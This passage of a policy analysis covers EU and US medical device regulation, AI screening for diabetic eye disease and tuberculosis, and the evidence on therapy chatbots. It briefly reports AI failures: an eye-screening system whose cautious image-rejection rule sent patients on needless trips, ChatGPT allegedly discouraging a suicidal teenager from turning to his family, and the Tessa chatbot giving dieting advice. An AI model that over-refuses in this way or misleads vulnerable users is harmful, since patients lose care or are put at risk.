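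The link to certification is clearer for a balloon used to treat severe diaphragmatic hernia before birth. In this condition, abdominal organs push into the chest of the fetus and stop its lungs from growing. Surgeons can temporarily block the windpipe with the balloon, which makes the lungs expand. In a trial published by Deprest and colleagues in 2021, 40% of babies with the severe form survived to leave hospital after this treatment, compared with 15% without it. *Lifesaving Treatments for the Tiniest Patients* reports that the balloon's maker decided not to recertify it in 2022 and that European hospitals rushed to buy up stock. At the trial's survival rates, losing the balloon without a replacement would have meant about 25 more deaths for every 100 severe cases.

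For kidney patients, the evidence is specialist opinion. In *Medical device regulation and dialysis practice*, the EuDial board, a group of European dialysis experts, concludes that niche devices are no longer available and that children's kidney care faces critical shortages.

*Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* reports a survey of 35 companies that make medical software. Of the 23 that had ever had more than one product, eight had discontinued one because of the MDR. Of the 26 that had planned a launch, six had cancelled one. Six companies had pulled a product from the EU while still selling it elsewhere, or were in the process of doing so. Ten were considering closing down, which is much weaker evidence than a discontinued product. The sample is small, and companies struggling with a law have more reason to answer a survey about it. A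 discontinued app may also have had few users or close substitutes.

Other devices are still on sale but at risk. The EXCOR, a pump made by the German company Berlin Heart, keeps children with heart failure alive, often while they wait for a transplant. Akodad and colleagues cite reports that recertification delays are restricting access to older devices for children like this one.

Nobody appears to have measured how many patients died or became sicker because a device left the market. Even counting the missing products is difficult. About 500,000 kinds of device are on the EU market, and *Evidence from clinical trials on high-risk medical devices in children* notes that no central database shows how many are approved for children. Doctors often use adult versions instead, so a shortage may show up only as a harder operation or a worse result. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation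 to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the planned reform, acknowledges that critical devices left the market after the MDR took effect and links the law's structural problems to worse patient care and safety. Estimates of how many injuries the stricter rules have prevented are equally hard to find.

### Later deadlines and guidance on orphan devices

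The EU first responded by postponing its deadlines. It delayed the start of the MDR from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic, as *Medical device regulation (MDR) in health technology enterprises* recounts. Older devices were then supposed to comply by May 2024, but the EU has since moved that deadline to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for most others. *Medical devices*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the repeated extensions to the certifiers' lack of capacity.

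An extension helps a maker that is waiting for a certificate, but does much less for a company that has concluded that sales of the children's catheter will never cover the certificate's cost. The latest extension generally covered only makers that had applied by May 2024. Extensions also make patients wait longer for the additional evidence that the law was supposed to provide.

In June 2024 the committee of national device regulators issued guidance on "orphan devices", meaning devices for conditions that affect at most 12,000 people a year in the EU. Akodad and colleagues explain that such a device must also fill a gap in treatment or be expected to work better than the alternatives. Certifiers may then accept limited clinical data before launch, as long as the maker follows patients closely afterwards, ideally more than 90% of those eligible. *The neonatal continuous glucose monitoring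 paradox* adds that makers of older devices can use data from off-label treatment (treatment for a purpose the device was not approved for). The results from Munich could therefore help a company certify a clot catheter for babies' hearts, if the device met the orphan definition.

Like accelerated approval for drugs, this gives patients early access while the evidence builds up. But the guidance is not binding and doesn't reduce any fees. A compliance cost of €10 million spread over five years comes to about €170 per patient with 12,000 patients a year, and almost €6,700 with 300. Following nearly every patient is also expensive for a small company.

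Certifiers may be reluctant to use this flexibility. The survey was sent to 40 of them, and the 13 that replied had rarely attached conditions to certificates for high-risk devices between August 2012 and May 2021. With so few replies, the result is only suggestive, but a certifier that wants to avoid blame for another scandal like PIP has good reason to ask for more data.

### The American exemption

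The United States has had a legal exemption for such products since 1990. Under the Humanitarian Device Exemption, a company can sell a device for a condition that affects no more than 8,000 Americans a year if the device is safe enough and has a "probable benefit", without having to prove that it works. Relative to population, the limit is similar to Europe's, at about 24 people per million compared with 27. A hospital's ethics board must oversee the device's use, and the company generally cannot profit from it unless it is for children.

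Akodad and colleagues compare three devices that went through this route. They chose the cases as illustrations, so these are not typical of all orphan devices.

| Device | Available in Europe | US exemption | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXCOR heart pump for children | 1990s | December 2011 | Full US approval in 2017 |
| Melody heart valve | October 2006 | January 2010 | Full US approval in 2015 |
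| Argus II retinal implant | March 2011 | February 2013 | Production ended in 2019 |

In all three cases, patients got access between two years and more than a decade earlier under Europe's old rules than under the American exemption. Europe has since tightened its rules without creating an equivalent exemption in law.

The two heart devices show how an exemption can work well. The FDA first allowed the EXCOR for children based on a study of 48 patients, and fully approved it once there was longer-term evidence. It allowed the Melody valve, made by the large company Medtronic, on condition that the company ran five-year studies after launch. Companies were allowed to make a profit on children's devices, which helped pay for them.

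Argus II, an implant that gave some vision to people blinded by the inherited disease retinitis pigmentosa, had a different problem. Few people bought it, and insurers' coverage was patchy. After the manufacturer cut most of its operations in March 2020, the 300 to 350 people with implants could not count on repairs or software updates until limited support resumed in 2023. Neither region required the company to plan for this. The MDR now requires six months' notice before some withdrawals, but does not oblige anyone to keep supplying the device. Without continued support, a patient may need surgery to remove the implant.

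### The proposed reform

On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the MDR. The proposal would end automatic recertification every five years (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*), set time limits for certifiers and create an easier route for orphan and breakthrough devices. It would also put some reusable surgical instruments and software in lower risk classes. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* calls the software change the most notable. The Commission expects total savings of €3.3 billion a year.

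Ending fixed renewals would help the children's catheter in the example. It earns €15,000 a year, so it could cover a single €200,000 certification in a little over 13 years, if the company was willing to wait that long. Under the present law, the company has to pay for a renewal after five years.

The Commission also wants lower fees for the smallest manufacturers. That would help start-ups, but it would not lower the fees on a large company's least profitable product, and a company like Medtronic may be the only supplier of a device for a rare condition. Several governments worry that the lower fees could leave certifiers, some of which are small businesses, short of money. If certifiers closed, the queues would get longer. Some governments also want the easier route to cover children's devices in general, according to the Council of the European Union.

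The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it said the law's key features would stay the same. That is a weak reason, because one of the changes ends routine recertification, which can reveal problems with a device that doctors have used for years. The Socialist group in the European Parliament had opposed abolishing recertification without a proper assessment (S&D Group's *S&Ds*).

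The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026. Pharma Deutschland, which represents the drug industry, welcomes the text in *MDR-Reform*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German certifiers, warns that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both groups have a financial interest in the outcome. The Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a final text before the reform can become law.

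### The AI Act and medical devices

Medical software that uses AI also falls under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. An AI device that needs a certifier's review under the MDR counts as high-risk under the Act. Its maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep records of how the system operates, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. The training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom doctors will use the device.

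The data requirement may prevent failures like those of pulse oximeters on dark skin, but it could be hard to meet for a rare disease, which may have too few patients for a representative dataset. A 2026 amendment widened the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help developers check how well a system works for different ethnic groups.

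The same amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. For AI in medical devices, they now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, they start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The European Parliament said the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary technical standards are ready first.

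Makers of medical AI still do not know whether these duties will ever fully apply to them. The amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements and left AI in machines to machinery law, but it did not do the same for medical devices. The device reform of December 2025 would take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Several governments support a single set of rules, and some of them want new AI requirements in the device law to fill the gap. The TÜV-Verband objects to the exemption. Even without the exemption, software that moved to a low enough risk class would no longer need a certifier, and would then usually fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

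Little is known about what the AI Act will cost small makers. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These are forecasts for all industries, made before lawmakers settled the final text. Device makers already need a quality management system under the MDR, which saves them one of the larger start-up costs, but collecting data on an underrepresented group of patients could easily cost more than the whole estimate. If the forecasts are roughly right, the MDR is the bigger obstacle for a small company, because the two estimates total at most €14,500, less than a tenth of the €200,000 in the catheter example. That would still take almost a full year's margin from a product that earns €15,000 a year.

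## AI that reads eye and chest images where specialists are scarce

Many clinics can take a medical image but have nobody on site who can interpret it. Software now interprets these images for two common diseases, diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis. The FDA set the assurance standard for the eye software in the United States, and WHO advises governments on the tuberculosis software. Both agencies had to decide whether to compare the software with an expert or with the care patients would otherwise get.

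### An eye exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 Americans a year to lose vision. Treatment works best before the patient notices a problem, so doctors recommend regular eye exams, but fewer than half of American patients keep to the schedule. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist. No doctor has to look at the photographs, and IDx-DR was the first diagnostic AI system the FDA authorized to work without a doctor.

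The decision rested partly on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs for the software after four hours of training. Professional photographers also took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and an expert reading center in Wisconsin graded those images. The software's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flagged) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The company had discussed both targets with the FDA in advance.

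The reading center was a tougher comparison than an ordinary eye exam. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. Testing in real clinics also showed that the software missed 13% of cases. An almost identical version had missed only 3% on laboratory images, so a regulator relying on that result would have underestimated how many cases the software would miss.

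The accuracy figures leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The reading center's grading was incomplete for 40 of them, and the software rejected the photographs of the other 33. The figures leave out 13% of Black participants (34 of 265) and 6% of white participants (34 of 557). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but comparing these two groups directly shows a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Cataracts may explain some of the gap, since cloudy lenses were much more common among the people left out. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a full grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

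The software also looks for only one disease. It did not flag 6 of 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Patients lose a chance to catch these diseases only if they use the software in place of a full eye exam they would otherwise have had.

### What young patients do with a referral

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, compared the software with the usual care, referral to an eye doctor. They randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes either to have the software exam during a regular diabetes appointment or to get a referral and an explanation of why the exam matters. Within six months, everyone in the software group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. Staff did the software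 exam on the spot, so full completion was almost guaranteed. The referral group's rate is more revealing, since these patients had received more encouragement than usual.

The software flagged 25 of the 81 people it examined, and 16 of the 25 (64%) then saw an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the referral group, but those patients had only been told to get a routine exam, not that they might have a disease. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 warnings were false alarms. Younger people's retinas reflect more light, and the software can mistake the reflections for deposits caused by the disease.

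The FDA's authorization covers only adults aged 22 and over. The lower specificity is a reason to ask for separate evidence on younger patients, who also have retinopathy less often. But the age limit excludes a group that often goes without an eye exam. Of the 35 participants who had never had one, 29 were on Medicaid and 22 were Black. They had gone without an exam in large part because they had been diagnosed more recently. After Wolf and colleagues adjusted for several factors at once, only the time since diagnosis was clearly linked to having had an exam.

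### When a less accurate test finds more disease

A clinic that tests all its diabetes patients with software will get more people with retinopathy to a specialist than ordinary referrals would detect if

s·f > a·d

where

- s is the software's sensitivity,
- f is the share of flagged patients who then see a specialist,
- a is the share of patients who would go for an ordinary eye exam,
- d is the share of cases that an ordinary exam detects.

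Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetes patients have the disease, close to the rate in the adult trial before researchers added higher-risk patients. If the AI detects 87.2% of cases and 64% of those patients follow up, as in the youth trial, 112 of the 200 reach a specialist. If instead half of all patients went for an ordinary exam and the doctor never missed a case, the clinic would find 100.

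The software could be much less accurate and still do better than relying on ordinary exams. To match them, it would need a sensitivity of 78% if half of patients would go for an exam, but only 34% if 22% would go, as in the youth trial. It would need 95% if 90% of patients would go for an exam that misses nothing and 95% of flagged patients would follow up. The 85% target is therefore too low to justify replacing an excellent eye doctor for patients who reliably see one, but far higher than necessary for patients who never would.

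These comparisons assume that patients the software clears do not also get an ordinary exam. They leave out the burden of false alarms and the other eye diseases a doctor might find.

More patients may go to follow-up appointments if they hear their results immediately. In a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, software flagged 275 of 827 patients. Of the flagged patients who got the result at once, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who were referred only after a person had graded their images. The human check adds a compliance cost to each use, and in this trial waiting for it also meant that fewer patients got care.

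### Which patients gained at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins Medicine, a Baltimore health system, began putting the software in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, compared these clinics with the others, using records of more than 17,000 adults with diabetes in each of two years.

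| Patients tested in the year | Clinics with software, 2019 | Clinics with software, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Huang and colleagues found that testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics with the software than at those without it. Testing rose more than average among Black patients and those on Medicaid. Among patients who preferred a language other than English, the rate rose only from 45.5% to 47.7%, but there were too few of these patients to draw a conclusion.

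The clinics did not get the software at random, and the pandemic disrupted care between the two years, so something else could have caused part of the difference. The study counts a software exam as a completed test and does not report how many flagged patients later saw a specialist. Almost all the patients lived in cities, so the study shows very little about rural areas, where specialists are often furthest away. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes the software, is an author of the adult trial, the youth trial and this study.

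### Paying for the camera

The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the software, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The company accepts legal liability for the software's results by contract, which removes one reason for a primary care doctor to avoid the software. But FDA authorization did not guarantee payment for the exam. American clinics had no specific billing code for an eye exam by autonomous software until January 2021, almost three years after the authorization.

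Clinics that serve poor, rural and minority patients have been slower to adopt the software, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. One obstacle is the camera, which is a fixed cost for the clinic. In a hypothetical case where the camera costs $12,000 installed and the clinic keeps $20 from each exam after other expenses, the clinic needs 600 exams to break even. A clinic that examines 1,000 diabetes patients a year would break even in about seven months, but a rural clinic that examines 100 would need six years. A higher payment for each exam or a cheaper camera would help the small clinic most.

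Digital Diagnostics has adapted the software to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast, and shows less of the retina. The company therefore ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, with advice from the FDA on its design. Small clinics had to wait for the results, but the study was hard to avoid because the new camera's images could hide signs of disease.

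### Tuberculosis X-rays in Bangladesh

Tuberculosis often shows up on a chest X-ray before a patient feels ill, but many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. Software can score each X-ray for how likely it is to show the disease. People who score above a chosen threshold then get a laboratory test, usually on sputum coughed up from the lungs. A false alarm therefore leads to an extra test but seldom to unnecessary treatment, while a missed case can leave someone ill and infecting others.

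*An evaluation of five AI products for TB screening and triaging* (2020) compared commercial products on X-rays that none of their makers had used for training. The X-rays came from 23,954 people aged 15 or over who visited three screening centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Three local radiologists read the same X-rays, and the study checked their readings and the products' against a molecular test for TB bacteria. All five products outperformed the radiologists. Using any of them to select people for the molecular test could have halved the number of tests while still catching more than 90% of cases.

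The software was less accurate for people over 60 and for people who had previously had tuberculosis. Old infections leave scars that are hard to tell apart from active disease on an X-ray. Average accuracy across all 23,954 people would have hidden the lower accuracy in these groups, much as an average error can hide a pulse oximeter's failure on dark skin.

### How WHO chose its comparison

WHO first reviewed this kind of software in 2016 and made no recommendation because there was too little evidence. In 2020, its experts looked at three independent evaluations of three products, without knowing the brand names. With each product set to catch 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases, they compared its false alarms with those of human readers in the same studies. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the results varied widely for both people and software, and the two ranges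 overlapped so much that there seemed to be little difference between them.

The experts noted that in many places, X-rays are read by general practitioners with no training in radiology, who may be less skilled than the readers in the studies. They concluded that the comparison might therefore underestimate the software's advantage. A general practitioner's reading is closer to what these patients would otherwise get than the expert reading center the FDA used, although WHO had no measurements of how well ordinary doctors read X-rays. One drawback the experts noted is that the software does not look for other lung diseases that a doctor might notice.

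WHO (2021) said in its guidelines that the software may replace human readers for people aged 15 and over. It made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. That standard is lighter than the FDA's, but it carries less risk because a laboratory test follows every positive reading. Before 2021, countries could already buy the software without a WHO recommendation, but governments often wait for WHO's advice before they spend money on a new technology.

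The recommendation covered only products that perform at least as well as the three in the review. Companies soon released new versions and new brands, which WHO had no evidence about. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit products for independent testing by FIND, a Geneva organization that evaluates diagnostic tests. *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) gives the results, and EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* reports that six products passed. WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software* sets out minimum performance requirements for manufacturers seeking prequalification. Central testing spares each country from repeating the whole evaluation.

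### Setting the threshold locally

A country cannot learn from a central test which score should count as positive, because WHO found that accuracy varied substantially between places, even for the same product at the same threshold. Patients in one place may have more lung scarring, for example, or come to the clinic at a later stage of the disease.

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* describes taking X-rays of a sample of local people, recording the software's scores and comparing them with laboratory results. The screening program can then work out how many cases it would miss and how many laboratory tests it would need at each possible threshold.

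The best threshold depends on how common the disease is among the people examined. The table below compares two thresholds for a hypothetical product. The lower one has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 74%, and the higher one has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88%. Tuberculosis affects 2% of people in the community program and 15% of patients with symptoms at a clinic.

| Per 10,000 people | Cases found | Cases missed | Laboratory tests |
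|---|---|---|---|
| Community, lower threshold | 180 | 20 | 2,728 |
| Community, higher threshold | 160 | 40 | 1,336 |
| Clinic, lower threshold | 1,350 | 150 | 3,560 |
| Clinic, higher threshold | 1,200 | 300 | 2,220 |

The lower threshold requires about 70 additional laboratory tests for each additional case found in the community program, compared with about nine at the clinic. A program with a tight budget might sensibly choose the higher threshold in the community and the lower one at the clinic. If a company sold both programs a product with the same fixed threshold, at least one would probably waste tests or miss cases it had the budget to find.

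Calibration is also a fixed cost. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a program needs about 138 confirmed cases. If 2% of people have the disease, it has to test about 6,900 people to find that many. Setting a separate threshold for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, such as people over 60, would require testing about 69,000 people unless the program recruited more from that group. Programs can save money by reusing old X-rays with known laboratory results, but these may come from patients unlike those the program serves.

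### Why the recommendation leaves out children

About 1.2 million children under 15 fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024, according to Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Sputum tests work particularly poorly for young children, who struggle to cough up sputum and whose samples often contain too few bacteria for a laboratory to detect. A reliable X-ray reading would therefore be more useful for a child than for an adult.

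WHO repeated its recommendation in a 2025 guideline, still only for people aged 15 and over. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, reports too little evidence on how accurate the software is in children or whether it helps them. Adults with tuberculosis often have lung cavities, which are easy to see. Children are more likely to have swollen lymph nodes or faint changes that software trained on adults could miss. A false negative would also be more dangerous in children than in adults, because a laboratory test is less likely to correct it. In the gain formula, both b and h are high for children, but nobody knows how high h is.

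The evidence is hard to collect because researchers often cannot establish which children have tuberculosis. *Computer-aided detection for radiological disease severity classification on chest radiograph in children*, published in June 2026, tested two products on X-rays from 526 children with the disease, only 57% of whom had it confirmed by laboratory tests. It tested whether the software could pick out severe cases, since children with milder disease can take a shorter, four-month treatment. Given one severe and one milder case, the products scored the severe one higher 76% to 82% of the time. That is promising for software whose makers did not train it on children's X-rays. But because all the children had tuberculosis, the study does not show whether the software can tell a sick child from a healthy one.

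Requiring the same proof for children as for adults could leave children without the software for many more years. A health program could instead let clinics use it only to add children to the list for further examination, never to rule out the disease. No child would then lose care because of a falsely low score, but false alarms would take up doctors' time and could lead some children to months of unnecessary treatment.

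### Three outcome trials for 1,357 devices

The eye and tuberculosis products went through far more testing than most medical AI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices. Only three of these were tested on a result that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or a return to hospital. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial of any kind.

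The trials also left out many of the people on whom doctors may use the devices. Nearly all excluded children, 5 of the 12 trials of heart devices excluded pregnant women, and some trials excluded people who did not speak English. Nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup. Three of those reported results by race or ethnicity, and none did so by language. Most of the 34 trials took place only in the United States and had fewer than 500 participants, too few to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy in a small group.

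The count of three may be too low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues could find only registered trials. They also had no comparison with devices that don't use AI, and most devices on the 510(k) route reach the market without a large clinical trial, whether or not they contain AI. The count excludes trials that measure only accuracy, so the 900-patient eye trial would not qualify. But earlier research had shown that finding and treating retinopathy early saves sight, so a trial showing that the test is accurate, combined with evidence that patients follow up, is good evidence of benefit.

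Accuracy is a weaker guide to benefit when the benefit depends on how busy staff respond to a warning. The review cites a model made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. More than half of US hospitals used it. But the model does not appear to have gone through FDA review, so it illustrates the absence of premarket review rather than a weak one.

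Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a trial with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a later one with at least 2,000 that measures outcomes and reports them by subgroup. The fixed cost of these trials could rule out products for rare diseases. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that software changes so fast that the tested version may be obsolete when the trial ends. Regulators might sensibly reserve the larger trial for devices whose errors are dangerous and hard to notice, and pay for subgroup data where the market is too small to cover the cost.

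### American clearance as a passport

Companies use FDA clearance to sell medical AI in other countries, including poor ones that cannot check the products themselves. Abulibdeh and colleagues call this clearance a "de facto passport". A standard that is too weak for Americans can therefore harm patients abroad whom nobody considered when setting it and whose results nobody monitors. A stricter standard could delay useful products for the same patients, as happened after the United States stopped using RotaShield.

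Their main example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that recommended cancer treatments. It agreed with local doctors in 33% of cases in Denmark and in 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. They describe it as FDA-cleared, although IBM appears to have sold it as advice software that did not need clearance. Disagreement is also weak evidence of harm, since guidelines and available drugs differ between countries. It does show that advice developed in American hospitals may not suit doctors elsewhere.

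European certification played a similar role for tuberculosis software. WHO's 2020 review covered the three products that had Europe's CE mark, which a company needs to sell a device there. But WHO also relied on independent evaluations in several populations and told countries to calibrate the threshold themselves. This is a useful model for other medical AI, because a government can accept a foreign check of a product's basic quality and spend its limited budget on testing the product with local patients.

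Local testing can also reveal problems unrelated to the patients. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described an eye-screening system they had observed in clinics in Thailand. The system gave a result within minutes, whereas nurses had previously sent photographs to an ophthalmologist and waited up to ten weeks. But in the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received, often because nurses had taken them in poorly lit rooms. In the American trial, where staff could retake photographs several times and use drops to widen the pupil, the software could not read the images of about 4% of patients.

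Google had designed the system to reject poor images rather than risk missing disease. This cautious rule did the most harm in clinics with the worst conditions. Nurses had to tell patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic, which could mean a long trip and a day off work. Some of the rejected images looked readable to the nurses, and an ophthalmologist might have been able to use them under the old system.

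## Therapy chatbots and generative AI in medicine

Therapy chatbots are harder to test than eye and chest software, which researchers can check against a laboratory test or an expert's reading. A conversation about depression has no correct answer to compare it with, and the patient may be alone when the chatbot gets something wrong. Regulators also have to consider that people who lose access to a purpose-built therapy app can turn to a general chatbot that no health regulator has reviewed.

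### Why Woebot closed

On June 30, 2025, Woebot Health retired Woebot, a chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches patients to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thinking. About 1.5 million people had used it, according to Woebot Health's *Provider Woebot For Adults Informational Booklet* (2024). Woebot interpreted what users typed and then followed a set of rules, rather than composing its own replies as generative AI does.

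*Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* covers 36,070 Woebot users, 55% of whom screened positive for depression. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that clinicians in three underserved rural communities in Ohio recommended the app to teenagers with signs of depression or anxiety, for use alongside therapy. A New Jersey health system offered it to adults, including some who were waiting for an appointment. But by June 2024, when founder Alison Darcy appeared on The TED AI Show's *AI therapy is here. What does it mean for you?* (2024), people needed an access code from a health care provider or an employer, so anyone who couldn't get one was shut out at least a year before the app closed.

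*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. Meeting them was already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had given developers no guidance on how to test products built on large language models. Her remaining team of nine is now working on something that will fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

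Her account is plausible but incomplete. Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* notes that the FDA had never evaluated or cleared Woebot's apps. People had nonetheless been using the chatbot since 2017. The lack of authorization probably did more to limit what the company could claim and who would pay than to keep people from using the chatbot. Since January 2025, for example, Medicare has paid for digital mental health treatments only if the FDA has cleared them.

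Woebot had also raised at least $107.5 million from investors, more than four times the $24 million that device makers in the 2010 survey reported spending, on average, to bring a moderate-risk device through the FDA. It could probably have afforded one authorization early on. But it had separate products for adults, teenagers and new mothers, and might have needed separate evidence for each.

FDA authorization would not have guaranteed Woebot's survival. Fierce Biotech's *Digital diabetes app maker Better Therapeutics shutters operations, lays off staff* describes two companies that closed even though the FDA had authorized their therapy apps. One, Pear Therapeutics, went bankrupt in April 2023 after failing to get insurers to pay enough for its programs. According to *The Woebot Obituary*, a blog post that quotes her interview with STAT, Darcy said newer conversational AI had hastened Woebot's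 shutdown.

These explanations are compatible, because free general chatbots reduced both the number of likely customers and the price they would pay. By 2025, Woebot may no longer have been able to recover a fixed compliance cost that it could have recovered in 2019, even though the FDA's standard had not become stricter.

### What the trials found

The early evidence for Woebot was thin. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, randomly assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to two weeks with the chatbot or to an electronic book about depression. Depression symptoms fell more in the chatbot group, but anxiety fell by about the same amount in both. Participants knew which treatment they were getting. A later trial, *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, deliberately recruited new mothers from underrepresented racial, ethnic and income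 groups. They used the chatbot a lot and liked it, but its effect on depression was modest.

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot produced stronger results. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. Among those with depression, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen after eight weeks by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group.

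A human monitored every interaction in the Therabot trial, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). Staff stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it gave medical advice. The 106 people with access used it for an average of about six hours each, so staff intervened roughly once every 23 hours of use. Such monitoring adds a compliance cost to each use, and a company that dropped it to save money could not rely on the trial as evidence of safety. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop Therabot, wants the field to proceed with "much greater caution", according to Geisel School of Medicine's *Regulators Struggle to Keep Up with the Fast-Moving and Complicated Landscape*.

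Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to exaggerate the treatment's benefit, because people who are waiting may put off looking for other help. The comparison is still fair for patients who really are on a waiting list. A trial in Ukraine is more relevant to those who can see a therapist. Spytska (2025) randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in war-affected areas to a chatbot or to three therapy sessions a week. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with a therapist. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come with time.

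### Who has no therapist

In August 2024, about 122 million Americans lived in areas the federal government had designated as short of mental health professionals. The shortage is worst outside cities. Andrilla and colleagues (2018) found that 65% of nonmetropolitan counties had no psychiatrist and 47% had no psychologist.

In cities, price is often the bigger obstacle. Bishop and colleagues (2014) found that only 55% of psychiatrists accepted private insurance in 2009–2010, compared with 89% of other doctors, and that 43% of psychiatrists accepted Medicaid. These figures show why a poor patient can live near many psychiatrists and still be unable to see one, though they are old and do not cover psychologists or social workers, who provide much of the country's therapy.

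A chatbot can also help people who already have a therapist. In CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?*, Darcy gives the example of a panic attack at 2 a.m., when hardly anyone can reach their therapist. But the chatbot adds only a little to the care these patients already get.

### Deaths, lawsuits and untested updates

The most serious allegations concern general chatbots and companion apps. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family for help. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death (Lazzaro 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*).

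Individual cases can show that a chatbot responded terribly, but not whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the software had no effect. A 1% change in either direction would be about 720 deaths. Nobody could detect such a change from news reports, and lawsuits would not count the suicides that chatbots prevented.

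Purpose-built tools have failed too. A trial with about 700 women found that Tessa, a rule-based chatbot, reduced their concerns about weight and body shape. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took Tessa offline after users reported that it gave them dieting advice, which is dangerous for people with eating disorders. The company that ran Tessa had added generative AI features since the trial, so people were using a different product from the one tested.

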